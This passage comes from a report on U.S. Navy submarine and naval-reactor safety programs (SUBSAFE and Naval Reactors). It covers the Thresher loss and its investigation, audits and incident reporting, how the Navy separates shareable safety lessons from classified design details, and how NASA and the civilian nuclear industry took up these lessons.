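NASA's team also pointed out that each added veto reduces the project manager's authority and makes it harder to hold the manager accountable for the outcome. Responsibility moves up to whoever is senior to everyone with a veto, and that person may know much less about the hardware. Rickover held that only one person can be responsible, and this is the best argument for NR's structure over SUBSAFE's. An outside task force on the shuttle took the opposite view in 2002, proposing that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety organization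 each hold one of three "keys" to a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think this a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a flight.

### Did the lesson change as it was passed on?

NASA and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board disagreed about whether NR, like SUBSAFE, separated technical authority from program management. In July 2003, NASA wrote that NR's structure was more like the shuttle program's than like SUBSAFE's. In both NR and the shuttle program, people settled technical disputes mostly within their own chain of command, while a submarine program manager had to get approval from a separate technical authority. Representatives of both NR and SUBSAFE had signed this comparison. Six weeks later, the Board wrote that both Navy programs had an approach that "separates the technical and funding authority from program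 management in safety matters." This claim supported the Board's main recommendation, an independent technical authority for NASA.

The board's description fits the officials who manage submarine construction. They cannot waive a reactor requirement, however late the ship is.

Inside NR, a project officer cannot overrule the technical sections. The head of the main technical section involved leads in resolving a dispute, and the project officer is one of the people consulted. In the shuttle program, the program manager took the lead and the engineers were consulted. But NR's project officers and technical heads all report to the director, who has final authority over the requirements and also runs the program and its budget. The board's claim about funding is especially hard to defend at the director's level.

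NASA's scale of independence supports its reading. The scale runs from 0, for people who check work on behalf of the program manager, to 5, for an outside body with its own funding. The team rated NR's head of reactor safety at 2, because he reported to the head of the program he was reviewing, and SUBSAFE's safety office at 3, because it reported to someone above the program.

NASA was right about the structure, and the lesson changed. In December 2002, NASA presented the separation of program management, technical authority and compliance checking as a feature of SUBSAFE, and said that NR took a different approach. By August 2003, the board was presenting separate technical authority as something the successful organizations had in common. The board may have disagreed with NASA's comparison, or it may have been looking at NR from the point of view of the people who build submarines. Either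 way, its report didn't mention that NR was an important exception.

NR has combined technical authority and program management under one person and kept an excellent safety record. The shuttle program combined them too and lost two crews, so the structure alone does not explain either result. NR's director had a technical background and served for eight years, so a director who approved a bad waiver might well still be in charge when it caused trouble. The director's staff were also required to object in writing. NR's reactors were designed with large safety margins and plenty of time for operators to respond. By NASA's account, failures on the shuttle and in submarines could become catastrophic much faster.

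The board's recommendation was still reasonable. NASA had already tried combined authority without most of these protections, and it could create a separate technical authority much sooner than it could reproduce the culture NR had built over 50 years. SUBSAFE was the better model for a separate authority. But a reader who relied on the board's summary would attribute NR's safety to a separation of authority that did not apply to its director, and might overlook the written dissents, the training and the director's long term of office.

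Outsiders can spot the mistake because the Navy let NASA publish a description of who reported to whom and who could approve what, without revealing anything about reactor design. If NR had kept its organization and procedures secret and allowed only a general statement about independent technical authority, outsiders could not have told that the board's version was incomplete.

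## Evidence, audits and incident reports

An engineer with the authority to reject bad parts needs someone to test them and report the results. In 1962, workers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard tested some of the pipe joints on USS *Thresher* and found about one in seven substandard. Neither the Navy's Bureau of Ships, which oversaw submarine design, nor the fleet's submarine commanders learned of this before *Thresher* sank. The Navy designed much of SUBSAFE to prevent a repeat.

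### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of submarines that were fast, quiet and able to dive much deeper than earlier American ones. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017), the submarine went to test depth, the deepest it was allowed to go, more than 40 times in its first months at sea. It also survived trials in which the Navy set off 10,000-pound explosive charges nearby. In July 1962 it entered the shipyard for work that was meant to take six months but took nearly nine. On April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 220 miles off Cape Cod, it sank with all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians.

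A naval court of inquiry reconstructed a probable sequence of events. Something in the engine room, most likely a pipe joint, failed and left an opening two to five inches wide. An electrical fault, probably caused by salt water, shut down the reactor, so the submarine could not drive itself upward. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze inside the piping and choked the flow.

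The evidence is strongest for the last step, because the court tested it. The court had the shipyard blow the tanks of *Tinosa*, a sister submarine still under construction, and ice blocked the strainers in the air lines. Before then, crews had tested these systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth.

The burst pipe is less certain. In a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article, members of a volunteer research team argue that major flooding was unlikely. The crew of *Skylark*, the escort ship, heard compressed air and then the collapse of the hull, but not the roar that a large leak at that depth should have made. The team thinks several smaller leaks made *Thresher* too heavy, and that it sank because it then lost propulsion and could not empty its tanks. A page on the veterans' site USS Virginia Base makes a similar case from one of *Thresher*'s last messages, which reported only "minor difficulties".

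The court warned at the time that people might come to accept conjecture as fact. The U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) acknowledges that the court could not determine the cause. SUBSAFE does not depend on knowing it, because the investigators found serious weaknesses in the piping, the air system, the operating procedures and the shipyard's records, and the Navy had good reason to correct all of them regardless of which one began the accident.

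### More than 400 suspect joints

Sullivan's estimate of more than 400 substandard joints came from applying the results for 145 tested joints to all 3,000 or so.

Workers had silver-brazed these joints by melting a silver alloy into the gap between two pipes. Nobody could see from outside how far the alloy had spread, and a weak joint could pass a pressure test and fail later. A five-inch joint had failed on USS *Barbel* during a dive, and a three-inch one on USS *Skate* at 600 feet under the polar ice. Ultrasonic testing, which came into use in early 1962, let inspectors measure how much of a joint had bonded. The Bureau of Ships wanted at least 40 percent of each joint to be bonded.

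The inspectors rejected 20 of the 145 joints, or 13.8 percent. At that rate, they would have rejected about 414 of 3,000. If they had picked the 145 at random, the true share could plausibly have been between 9 and 20 percent, or roughly 270 to 610 of the 3,000 joints.

But the U.S. Navy's court found that the test team had started with joints that were easy to reach and had no insulation around them, so the sample was not random. Joints in cramped spaces were harder to braze and may well have been worse, in which case 414 is too low. On the other hand, the shipyard had remade some of the 3,000 joints during the overhaul, and it tested all of those and found them sound. Applying the 14 percent to them makes the estimate too high.

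Results from two other submarines suggest the figure is roughly the right size. Inspectors rejected about 22 percent of the joints they tested with ultrasound on both *Sculpin* and *Skipjack*, which would mean about 670 bad joints on *Thresher*, but the *Skipjack* group included 59 joints that had already failed another inspection. Captain John Guerry, an officer at the Portsmouth yard, told the court that his staff had also tested 109 *Skipjack* joints "on a random basis" and rejected 18 (U.S. Navy, *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry*, 1963). That rate, 16.5 percent, would mean about 500 bad joints on *Thresher* if its joints were similar.

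A substandard joint was not necessarily about to fail. *Thresher*'s original joints had survived dozens of deep dives and the explosions. The 400 are best understood as joints the Navy would have rejected if it had tested them, not as likely leaks. Still, one failure in the wrong place could sink the submarine.

The yard's decision to stop testing is more troubling than the estimate. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships had told the shipyard to keep at least one ultrasonic team at work throughout the overhaul and to examine as many joints as possible. By November 29 the team had tested 145 joints. The quality staff reported the results and asked whether to strip the insulation from more pipes. On December 4 the yard's managers decided not to. According to a 2021 article by the same volunteer team for the U.S. Naval Institute, the managers wanted to avoid delay, and many senior officers thought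 that a joint which had survived so much must be sound. *Thresher* then stayed in the yard until April because other work ran late, so there may have been time for many more tests.

The managers never told the Bureau of Ships about the results or the decision. They had not reported the *Skipjack* results either, and Guerry did not believe those results had made anyone at the yard worry about *Thresher*. The court also found that the yard sometimes treated specifications as goals rather than requirements, and that no Navy organization had submarine safety as its only job. The public learned most of this only after a lawsuit forced the Navy to start releasing the court's records in 2020. CBS News reported that the Navy had still blacked out details such as the test depth.

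### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE requires people to prove that they did the work properly. Suppose a seawater pipe needs replacing during a submarine's long overhaul. The planners look up the pipe in the boundary books and find that it is inside the SUBSAFE boundary, so only an organization that NAVSEA has evaluated and authorized may work on it.

The work then has to satisfy requirements in four areas:

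- design: the drawings must specify a pipe and joints that can take the pressure
- material: the pipe must be made of the right metal, which staff check from the purchase contract through delivery and storage to installation
- fabrication: the workers must make the joints by an approved method
- testing: inspectors must check the finished joints and put the system under pressure

Each step requires objective quality evidence, which NASA's interim report defined as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service that is based on "verifiable observations, measurements, or tests". This evidence includes welding records, ultrasonic results and pressure readings, signed by the people who did the work. An independent reviewer checks the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If a joint's record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the joint, however good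 it may be.

*Thresher*'s pressure-test records were so poor that the court had trouble working out which joints the yard had tested. Keeping records also takes time. Guerry said his staff tested many more joints on *Skipjack*, where they did not write down which joint was which, than on *Thresher*, where they had to identify each one and "let paperwork bog them down". The quicker method found more bad joints, but afterwards nobody could say which joints they had tested. A program that requires evidence therefore has to allow enough time and staff to collect it, or people will inspect less.

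Replacing the pipe also means disturbing something the Navy has already certified, which requires a procedure called re-entry control. Before starting, the workers need written authorization that describes the job and the standards it must meet. The people who authorize, do and certify the work all sign. Someone independent then checks that the documents are complete, and the yard cannot close the job until the test results and certifications are in order. On a new submarine, re-entry control begins with the first inspection of a component before testing. In 1963 the court had found no standard method at Portsmouth for tracking which parts workers had removed from a ship or put out of use.

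When a submarine's overhaul is nearly finished, auditors carry out a certification audit. They look at a sample of all the SUBSAFE work, check some of the installed equipment and read the evidence behind it. They also do "vertical" audits, in which they follow a single critical component, such as a valve in the emergency ballast system, through all its records. NAVSEA's auditors do this for at least three components on an overhauled submarine. By then the shipyard must have done its own audits and completed 95 percent of its re-entry paperwork. The auditors write up each fault on a card, and the yard has to resolve the serious faults before the submarine can move to the next stage.

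Next comes the "fast cruise", in which the crew runs the submarine as if at sea while it stays tied to the pier. On *Thresher*'s fast cruise, the crew needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak, far too long for a real one at depth. After the fast cruise, the submarine goes out for sea trials that test it in small steps. Officials then review the evidence again before they let it operate without restrictions. For a new submarine, delivery usually comes about three months after the fast cruise starts.

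NAVSEA does not do certification audits for overhauls of less than six months. The organization that did the work audits itself, and so does the fleet command that will operate the submarine. For these overhauls, NAVSEA relies on functional audits, which examine an organization instead of a ship. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a presentation to the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, drew the same distinction. If a certification audit finds that a weld record is missing, the shipyard has to deal with that weld. Functional auditors would ask how the yard's procedures had let the record go missing and whether it could happen again. They watch people at work, and they audit design offices, contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters.

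Certification can also lapse. The Navy schedules inspections and tests of the hull and other critical parts, and if a crew or shipyard misses one, the submarine may not be allowed to dive until the check is complete or NAVSEA grants a waiver.

Audits can miss problems because auditors read only a sample of the records and suppliers can falsify records, as one foundry did for years with strength tests on submarine steel. Evidence that a part matches its drawing also does not show that the drawing is right. Discovering that *Thresher*'s air system would freeze would have required a full test under realistic conditions, not just better paperwork.

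### The record after 1963, and the lapse of the 1980s

At the rate of losses before 1963, the Navy would have lost about 13 more submarines by the time Sullivan testified in 2003. It lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said the evidence indicated a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. He may be right, but experts still dispute what sank it. No certified submarine has been lost, but that claim leaves out the Navy's failure to certify *Scorpion*, which it was still sending to sea five years after it created the program.

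SUBSAFE began to weaken in the early 1980s. NAVSEA ordered a full evaluation in 1984 and set up the independent safety office the next year. The office's auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several components failed in ways that raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts, who reviewed the program at submarine facilities between 1986 and 1988. The loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made their review more urgent.

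Besides the complacency that Sullivan described to Congress, the reviewers found that staff had become lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration. Staff also saw standards as goals, which was almost exactly what the court of inquiry had criticized at Portsmouth in 1963. The habit had come back even though the Navy had written the requirements down, trained people to follow them and audited them for two decades.

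*Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019), a Navy article, reports Sullivan's later explanation. In his account, people build a good safety program after an accident, and it works. After a couple of generations, the managers have never experienced the accident, and they relax until there is another one. This fits the dates, since an engineer who was 40 when *Thresher* sank would have been over 60 by 1984.

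The Navy caught the problem through its auditors and the component failures, without losing a submarine, and it ordered the first evaluation before the *Challenger* disaster. But audits alone had not kept people from becoming complacent. The reviewers concluded that safety staff also needed enough authority and freedom from outside pressure to act on what they found.

### How NR reports small problems

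NR tries to learn from problems long before they resemble an accident. According to NASA's second report on the exchange, crews and other units have to report any departure from normal operating conditions, including equipment or people not performing as expected. Even a training or administrative problem can lead to a report. The unit describes what happened and proposes a way to prevent a recurrence. Engineers at headquarters review the proposal, and copies of the report go to the director and to other organizations in the program that might have the same problem.

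NR ranks problems in a pyramid, with deficiencies, the smallest and most common, at the bottom, near misses in the middle and incidents at the top. A reactor accident would be the peak. Managers usually hold a formal review of a near miss. After an incident, the ship's commanding officer or the head of the facility must write directly to the director. Headquarters gets involved in every incident and some near misses, and the director can take up even a minor deficiency. NR's threshold is so low that an "incident" may be something another organization would hardly notice, such as a small amount of radioactive contamination on someone's skin.

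NR teaches this way of thinking to officers who are about to take command. One instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity, the amounts involved in a disaster. A second talks about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The officers are taught that if they take care of the picocuries, they should never have to deal with the megacuries.

If, for example, an operator reaches for the wrong valve during a drill and a colleague stops them in time, the people involved meet as soon as possible for what NR calls a critique. They establish what happened and how, and decide on any immediate fix, but do not assign blame. If the event is significant enough, senior managers hold a separate meeting to look for the underlying causes.

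NR sorts causes into four categories: procedures, material, personnel and design. An event can have several causes. Here the operator may have been careless (personnel), the instructions may have been ambiguous (procedures) and the two valves may have looked alike (design). Retraining the operator would not fix the instructions or the valves. Sullivan made a similar argument about near misses in his 2019 lecture. He said that an accident usually takes several failures in a row, and that fixing only the most obvious one leaves the rest in place.

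Someone is then assigned to each correction, and NR tracks it until it is done. NR also checks later whether the correction worked, which is why it calls the process closed-loop. If operators still confuse the valves after the crew relabels them, the problem is not solved. Meanwhile, other ships with the same valves can change their labels before anyone there makes the same mistake.

Crews also write critiques of events too small to report, and outside examiners later read them to see how well each crew finds its own faults. NR does the same with shipyards and laboratories. Each site lists its weaknesses before an evaluation, and the evaluators criticize it for any it missed. This gives managers a good reason to report a fault themselves, because they will look worse if an inspector finds it first.

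It is harder to know how much the people in the system fear blame. NR holds individuals responsible for safety, and the director who receives a captain's incident reports also decides who may join the program as an officer. A captain could reasonably worry about sending him many reports. The shipyard in Portsmouth gave its workers firmer protection for non-nuclear work. Its agreement with the local union barred managers from using the results of a critique to discipline anyone, although a worker who hid a mistake could be punished.

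In 1962, the year before *Thresher* was lost, managers at the Portsmouth yard kept the results of the joint tests to themselves for more than four months. By 2002 the yard was holding about 140 critiques of non-nuclear work a year and writing up the most important as "trouble reports" for the other naval shipyards. If a problem might affect another yard, Portsmouth had to send a preliminary warning within 24 hours. It had to send a full report on the causes, the extent of the problem and how to prevent it within 10 days.

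The main doubt about NR's pyramid is whether small problems warn of large ones. The idea comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial accidents, and it works best when the same habits cause both small and large problems. An operator who skips steps in a drill, for example, may skip them in an emergency. But a rare design flaw may cause a large problem without causing small ones first. If no one had run *Thresher*'s air system long enough for ice to form, no one could have reported minor cases of ice. NR partly covers this gap by analyzing unlikely worst cases without waiting for reports of trouble.

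The volume of reports is another difficulty. NR's nine land-based prototype reactors alone had produced about 12,000 by 1991, many of them about minor problems such as blown fuses and loose wires. Someone has to read them all and notice the few that matter. NR has a large technical staff for this, but an organization that copied the low reporting threshold without hiring the engineers might miss important reports among the trivial ones.

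### Teaching from accidents

Both programs use accidents to remind people why the paperwork matters. NAVSEA's submarine staff at headquarters must attend annual training centered on *Thresher*. They watch a video about its loss and then listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Neither Sullivan nor NASA said the recording was of *Thresher*. The training also covers *Challenger* and a 1988 fire aboard the submarine *Bonefish*, although SUBSAFE does not deal with fires.

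This kind of training is meant to counter the forgetting that Sullivan described. Few of the people in the room are old enough to remember 1963, but they can hear what a failure sounds like. It is hard to measure whether the effect lasts into routine work such as checking weld records, and the Navy has offered no figures.

NR has had no reactor accident of its own, so its staff study the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the Chernobyl disaster and the 1961 explosion that killed three men at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident and another 100 went off as it began, so the operators could not tell which ones mattered. NR allows an alarm only if the operator needs to respond to it, and its plants do not routinely run with unresolved alarms. NR's contractors also receive the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bulletins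 about faulty parts in civilian plants, and they fix or replace any of the same parts in naval reactors.

The *Challenger* seminar is the most developed example. NR based it partly on *The Challenger Launch Decision*, sociologist Diane Vaughan's book about how NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage to the rocket seals as normal. The seminar covers the engineering first, so the audience understands what people at NASA knew before the launch, and what they could have worked out, before discussing why the engineers who objected did not prevail. By May 2003, 143 sessions had drawn more than 5,000 people, or about 35 per session, few enough for a real discussion.

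*Challenger* had nothing to do with reactors, which may have made it easier to discuss, since nobody at NR had to defend a decision that they or their colleagues had made. A presidential commission had published the evidence, so NR could go through the whole case, including test data, drawings and the arguments of the night before the launch. It could also invite NASA to sit in without worrying about secrets. An outsider could not have studied *Thresher* in the same way in 2003, when most of the court's evidence was still classified.

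## The line between a safety lesson and a secret design

NR's own experience was harder to share than the *Challenger* case because engineers learn most from the details of real equipment, and the Navy protects those details. NR could still share a lesson when outsiders could use it without learning what would make the design useful to a rival.

NR's written policy comes close to this. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (1995), in a public account of a review of its secrecy rules, told staff to separate, as far as feasible, information that would help a foreign country and release the rest.

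NR's way of auditing shipyards is easy to share because a hospital or an airline could copy it, yet it would give almost no help to a country trying to build a quieter submarine. The engineer responsible for a requirement joins the audit team. According to NASA, this lets the engineer see firsthand whether people are carrying out the requirement, whereas an ordinary auditor with a checklist may not know it in detail.

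### Six levels, from decisions to designs

The closer a subject came to the hardware, the less the Navy told outsiders about it.

Naval Reactors (NR) was most open about how it makes decisions. NASA described NR's concurrence process and how its director keeps informed. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. The captain of a nuclear ship writes to the director every three months, or every month while the ship is in for maintenance. The public has not seen these letters.

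The next level is general safety principles. For example, NR avoids changing a design or operating procedure unless the change has a clear benefit. Another principle, defense in depth, has its own heading below.

NR also disclosed the steps of some procedures, including its seven-phase test of a new reactor plant. Inspectors first check that workers have installed everything as drawn, including the pipe hangers and wiring. Staff then calibrate the instruments, run each system alone and run the systems together, starting at low temperatures and pressures. A team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director personally authorizes the reactor's first startup. A final calibration and a sea trial follow. A group representing the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and NR's local office approves the tests, and its decisions must be unanimous. Throughout, the testers compare their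 measurements with limits set in advance. NASA's report does not give those limits, but another organization could copy the sequence and set its own.

Facts about a failure are more sensitive, because a failure happens to a particular piece of equipment. When Sullivan told Congress about the ice in *Thresher*'s air system, he said the system had failed at test depth but did not say how deep that was.

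The Navy withholds most of its numerical requirements but publishes some, such as the limit of 5 rem a year on a worker's radiation dose, which NR had imposed on itself before it became the federal limit in 1994. That limit shows how NR protects people and reveals very little about its reactors. The pressure a hull valve must withstand would interest a safety engineer just as much, but anyone who knew it could estimate how deep the submarine can go, because water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every 33 feet of depth.

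The last level is the design itself. In its 2025 overview, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes a typical plant. Pumps push pressurized water through the reactor and on to steam generators, where it heats a separate loop of water to make the steam that drives the turbines. This description would fit many civilian power stations. It leaves out the dimensions and arrangement of the parts and the makeup of the core.

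These levels are only a rough guide to what NR will release, because officials decide topic by topic. In 1995 NR's classification guide had more than 600 topics, over 250 of them unclassified. Some topics stayed secret even though they appeared to concern public health and safety, because technical secrets might be mixed in with them.

Sharing organizational lessons may also carry risk. In the 1995 review, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program warned that training, testing, oversight and maintenance are of significant interest to a country building a nuclear navy, because a program that handles them badly can be ineffective or even dangerous. Yet NR discussed all of these with NASA and let NASA publish an account. The most likely explanation is that a general account gives a rival little it can use quickly. A foreign navy could read that NR's director interviews every candidate for its headquarters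 staff, but it would still have to find the candidates and spend decades training them.

### Defense in depth

NASA's remark that NR's mostly classified requirements stress defense in depth is probably the clearest example of the Navy describing a secret without revealing it.

NASA's report has a diagram of six barriers that stand between a hazard and an accident:

- fail-safe design, so that a part that breaks leaves the plant in a safe state
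- self-regulation, so that the reactor tends to steady itself without anyone touching the controls
- large margins between normal operation and damage
- long response times, so that trouble develops slowly
- operators who can step in and back each other up
- redundancy, or spare equipment that can take over

The diagram is based on an idea from the psychologist James Reason, who compared barriers against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses in the barriers, and an accident happens only if they line up.

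Adding barriers makes a plant safer, but much less so if the barriers can fail together. Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose that whatever defeats the first barrier always defeats the second. The plant then has only two real barriers, even though a simple count would still give three, and the chance that all of them fail rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

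Something like this may have happened on *Thresher*. In Sullivan's account, a single leak both made the submarine heavier and shut down the reactor that could have driven it upward.

NR tries to find such connections by requiring several different safety analyses from different groups, hoping that one group will notice what another missed. It also forbids crews to put off a repair just because a backup is available. If the main pump breaks, for example, the ship then depends on the spare.

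An outsider can apply all of this without knowing anything about naval reactors. An engineer at a chemical plant can ask how many things must fail before a tank bursts, and whether a single power cut would cause two of those failures. Defense in depth was already standard in civilian nuclear power, so NR revealed very little by mentioning the principle, and a reader who knew that field would not have learned much from NASA's remark alone. The repair rule and the separate analyses are more useful because they show what NR does to keep the barriers working.

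### Where the line is hard to draw

The safety lesson from *Thresher* is fairly easy to separate from the secret design. The main lesson from its air system is to test an emergency system for as long, and under as much pressure, as a real emergency would require. People can understand this without knowing the submarine's depth. The shipyard doing the test does need to know the depth, but it has clearance.

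Still, a foreign submarine builder could use the lesson too, by drying the air in its own ships, so the Navy's disclosure may have made a rival's submarines slightly safer. It did not make American submarines easier to find or sink, and the Navy evidently thought the rival's gain acceptable. A safety lesson can therefore be distinct from a secret design and still help a rival.

Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, is a harder case. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission put Rickover in charge of building the country's first civilian nuclear power station there, and it began operating in December 1957. NR released the engineering drawings, material specifications, operating instructions and a series of safety analyses. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program later said that it had in effect released the entire technology of a nuclear power station. NR and the Bettis laboratory also wrote *The Shippingport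 Pressurized Water Reactor* (1958), a 608-page book for a conference in Geneva that year. The American Nuclear Society's *First Criticality at Shippingport* notes that the book explains many of the design choices.

NR could publish so much about Shippingport because a power station does not have to be small, quiet or able to survive a nearby explosion. But NR-HA, the association of NR alumni, describes Shippingport as sharing many characteristics with the naval plants of the time, so the documents must have given some help to anyone who wanted to put a similar reactor in a ship. The United States accepted this because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry.

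NR published information about zirconium, a material used inside its secret reactors. A reactor needs a metal that can hold the fuel, resist corrosion in hot water and absorb very few of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Natural zirconium seemed to absorb too many. In December 1947 Rickover learned that the cause was hafnium, which makes up about 2 percent of natural zirconium, and that researchers had managed to remove it. He chose zirconium at once. *History of the Development of Zirconium Alloys for Use in Nuclear Reactors* (Rickover, Geiger and Lustman, 1975) reports that the first alloy planned for *Nautilus* corroded faster as time went on, and that engineers found a better one partly because a little stainless steel accidentally fell into a test ingot.

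In 1955 a commercial publisher brought out *The Metallurgy of Zirconium*, one of eleven technical books that NR sponsored. NR expected to need a million pounds of zirconium a year, and companies could not make it without knowing the specifications and the production process. Sharing this information worked well. NR signed its first big zirconium contract in 1956 at just under $10 a pound, and over the next several years it bought more than ten million pounds at an average of about $6. A later zirconium alloy, Zircaloy-4, went into most new naval reactors and most civilian ones.

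Here an outsider and a rival wanted the same information for the same reason. NR shared it anyway because it gained a supply industry in return. By 1995 the process for making zirconium cheaply was known worldwide, and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program used it as an example of something that would no longer be worth protecting. So the distinction between a safety lesson and a secret design shows when sharing does little harm. A government may still decide to share something more harmful if it gets enough in return, or if the secret will soon be out.

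Visits to foreign ports are the opposite case. A host government might reasonably want to check the safety of a reactor in its harbor. The 1995 reviewers spent more time on this problem than on any other part of their criteria. They concluded that the United States could not let a foreign government analyze the technology for safety without also helping it build its own reactors. An AI developer would be in the same position if it could not explain a failure without explaining how it had trained the model.

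Rickover's trip to the Soviet Union with Vice President Richard Nixon in July 1959 showed how closely a safety lesson and a secret design can be connected. Atomic Insights' *Root cause of Naval Reactors policy of strict secrecy about nuclear propulsion* quotes the historian Francis Duncan's accounts of Rickover's visit to the *Lenin*, a nuclear icebreaker. The Soviets first gave the visitors a superficial tour, but Rickover insisted on seeing more and spent two to three hours in the plant. He thought it unsafe to put all three reactors in one compartment, because a radiation leak from one would make the others unreachable. He could judge this only by seeing the plant's layout, and he came home convinced that no foreigner should see the layout of an American plant.

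Two weeks before that tour, Rickover had shown a senior Soviet official around Shippingport and given him a packet of books about it. He was willing to share information about land reactors, but not naval ones. Even an expert can be misled by a brief look. After visiting the *Lenin*, Rickover concluded that the Soviets probably had no nuclear submarines yet, but their first had gone to sea under nuclear power the year before.

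Foreign ports therefore receive American guarantees and NR's published safety record instead of a design they could examine. The record is good, but the host government has to trust NR's past performance.

### Sharing the secrets themselves with allies

Britain and Australia get much more, because the United States has agreed by treaty to share protected information with them. General advice about defense in depth would not be enough for either country to run a nuclear submarine, because its crews need the operating limits and its shipyards need the drawings.

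Britain was the first country with which NR shared naval propulsion technology. The 1958 agreement between the two countries covers materials and equipment as well as information. Under it, Britain bought a complete American reactor plant for its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. In recent years the two countries have expanded the exchange to improve the technology on both sides.

Australia is starting with much less experience. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes three phases of AUKUS. In the first, American submarines visit Australia more often while NR helps the country develop the workforce, facilities and regulators it will need. In the second, the United States plans to sell Australia at least three *Virginia*-class submarines from the early 2030s. Australian sailors will go through American nuclear training and serve on American submarines, and American shipyards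 will teach Australian workers to do major overhauls. The third phase introduces a new class of submarine that combines a British design with American technology. Britain expects its first in the late 2030s and Australia in the early 2040s.

The first three Australian officers finished their training at the Navy's reactor school in South Carolina in January 2024. A new agreement between the three governments, in force since January 2025, allows the transfer of reactor equipment and fuel as well as information. The Pentagon finished a review of AUKUS in December 2025, and the partnership's main plan was still intact at the start of 2026.

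An ally that receives the full technical information can see exactly what a rule requires and train on the same equipment. But this sharing takes years to arrange, and the ally must protect the secrets as carefully as the United States does. The sharing is mainly meant to build up the ally's fleet, with safety as a necessary part. The ally cannot pass what it learns to a civilian power company.

The partly classified sessions with NASA in June 2003 were a middle option between a treaty and a public summary. The published account left out the details, but the people who wrote it had at least seen more than they could print.

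### What readers lose when the details are removed

Advice without details can become so general that people agree with it but change nothing. For example, an engineer could accept the NR saying "Expect the worst to happen", known as Bowman's Axiom, without doing anything differently. The former submarine officer who writes Atomic Insights complains more broadly that NR's secrecy has outlasted the Cold War. He thinks its training methods and its data on materials and complete reactor systems would be very useful to civilian builders.

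He is probably right about the usefulness. His point about the Cold War has weakened since he wrote around the end of 2013, as the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program now reports growing concern about the submarines that non-allied countries are acquiring. Publishing the procedure along with the principle is a better answer to vague advice. For instance, NASA listed the questions NR's auditors ask about a critical component, including who installed it, who inspected the work, where those people's training records are, who witnessed the test and where the material came from. An engineer in another industry could use that list the same day, and it contains no secrets.

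Readers may also be unable to see why a rule exists. Suppose, as an invented example, that NR limited the speed of a pump. The limit might prevent wear, in which case a civilian plant should consider adopting it. But it might instead keep the pump quiet enough that a sonar operator can't hear it, in which case a civilian plant that copied the rule would lose output without any benefit. NR encourages its engineers to write "Why?" documents that record the reasons for technical decisions, and Rickover insisted that operators understand why they do things as well as what to do.

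The Navy can often explain a rule by describing the failure it prevents, as it did with the ice in *Thresher*'s pipes. If the reason is secret, officials could still tell outsiders whether the rule serves safety or some military purpose. Outsiders would not know enough to adapt the rule intelligently, but they would know not to copy rules that serve a military purpose instead of safety.

The hardest problem is that harmless facts can together reveal a secret. A reactor's heat output is the mass of water flowing through it each second, times the heat needed to warm a kilogram of that water by one degree, times the water's rise in temperature. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a maintenance report says the pumps move 1,000 kilograms of water a second and a training paper says the water gets 30 degrees Celsius hotter. Hot pressurized water takes roughly 5 kilojoules per kilogram per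 degree, so anyone who reads both documents can work out that the reactor produces about 150 megawatts of heat, though neither one states its power.

Officials call this the compilation or mosaic problem. Before the 1995 review, an intelligence analyst briefed the reviewers on how a knowledgeable person could piece together an accurate picture of secret technology from facts that seem trivial. The problem gets worse with time because published facts stay public, and an official releasing a new one may not remember those already released.

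NR protects its secrets by using one classification guide for the whole program instead of letting each site write its own. Officials who share a guide are more likely to notice when two releases could together reveal something classified. Leaving out numbers helps even more, because readers can't use a description of who must sign a letter to calculate a classified figure.

The mosaic argument is also easy to abuse, because almost any fact could be part of some larger picture. The executive order that governed classification in 1995 allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts only if the combination revealed something the separate facts did not, and only if that new information itself met the standard for secrecy. The test is sensible, but it depends on officials applying it honestly. In July 1995 an office in the Department of Energy asked whether NR's secrecy practices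 matched those of the department's other programs, and one of its questions concerned a compilation from 1988. NR investigated and concluded that its practices were consistent, but did not say what the compilation contained.

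## What the nuclear industry and NASA did with the lessons

The civilian nuclear industry and NASA both received detailed accounts of the Navy's methods, but both made most of their reforms after a disaster. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded a permanent organization, led at first by retired naval officers, that still inspects American nuclear plants. NASA created new offices after the *Columbia* disaster and soon reorganized them. More than 20 years later, its safety advisers still count technical authority among its biggest problems.

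### Rickover's advice after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Eight weeks later, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how the Navy kept its own reactors safe.

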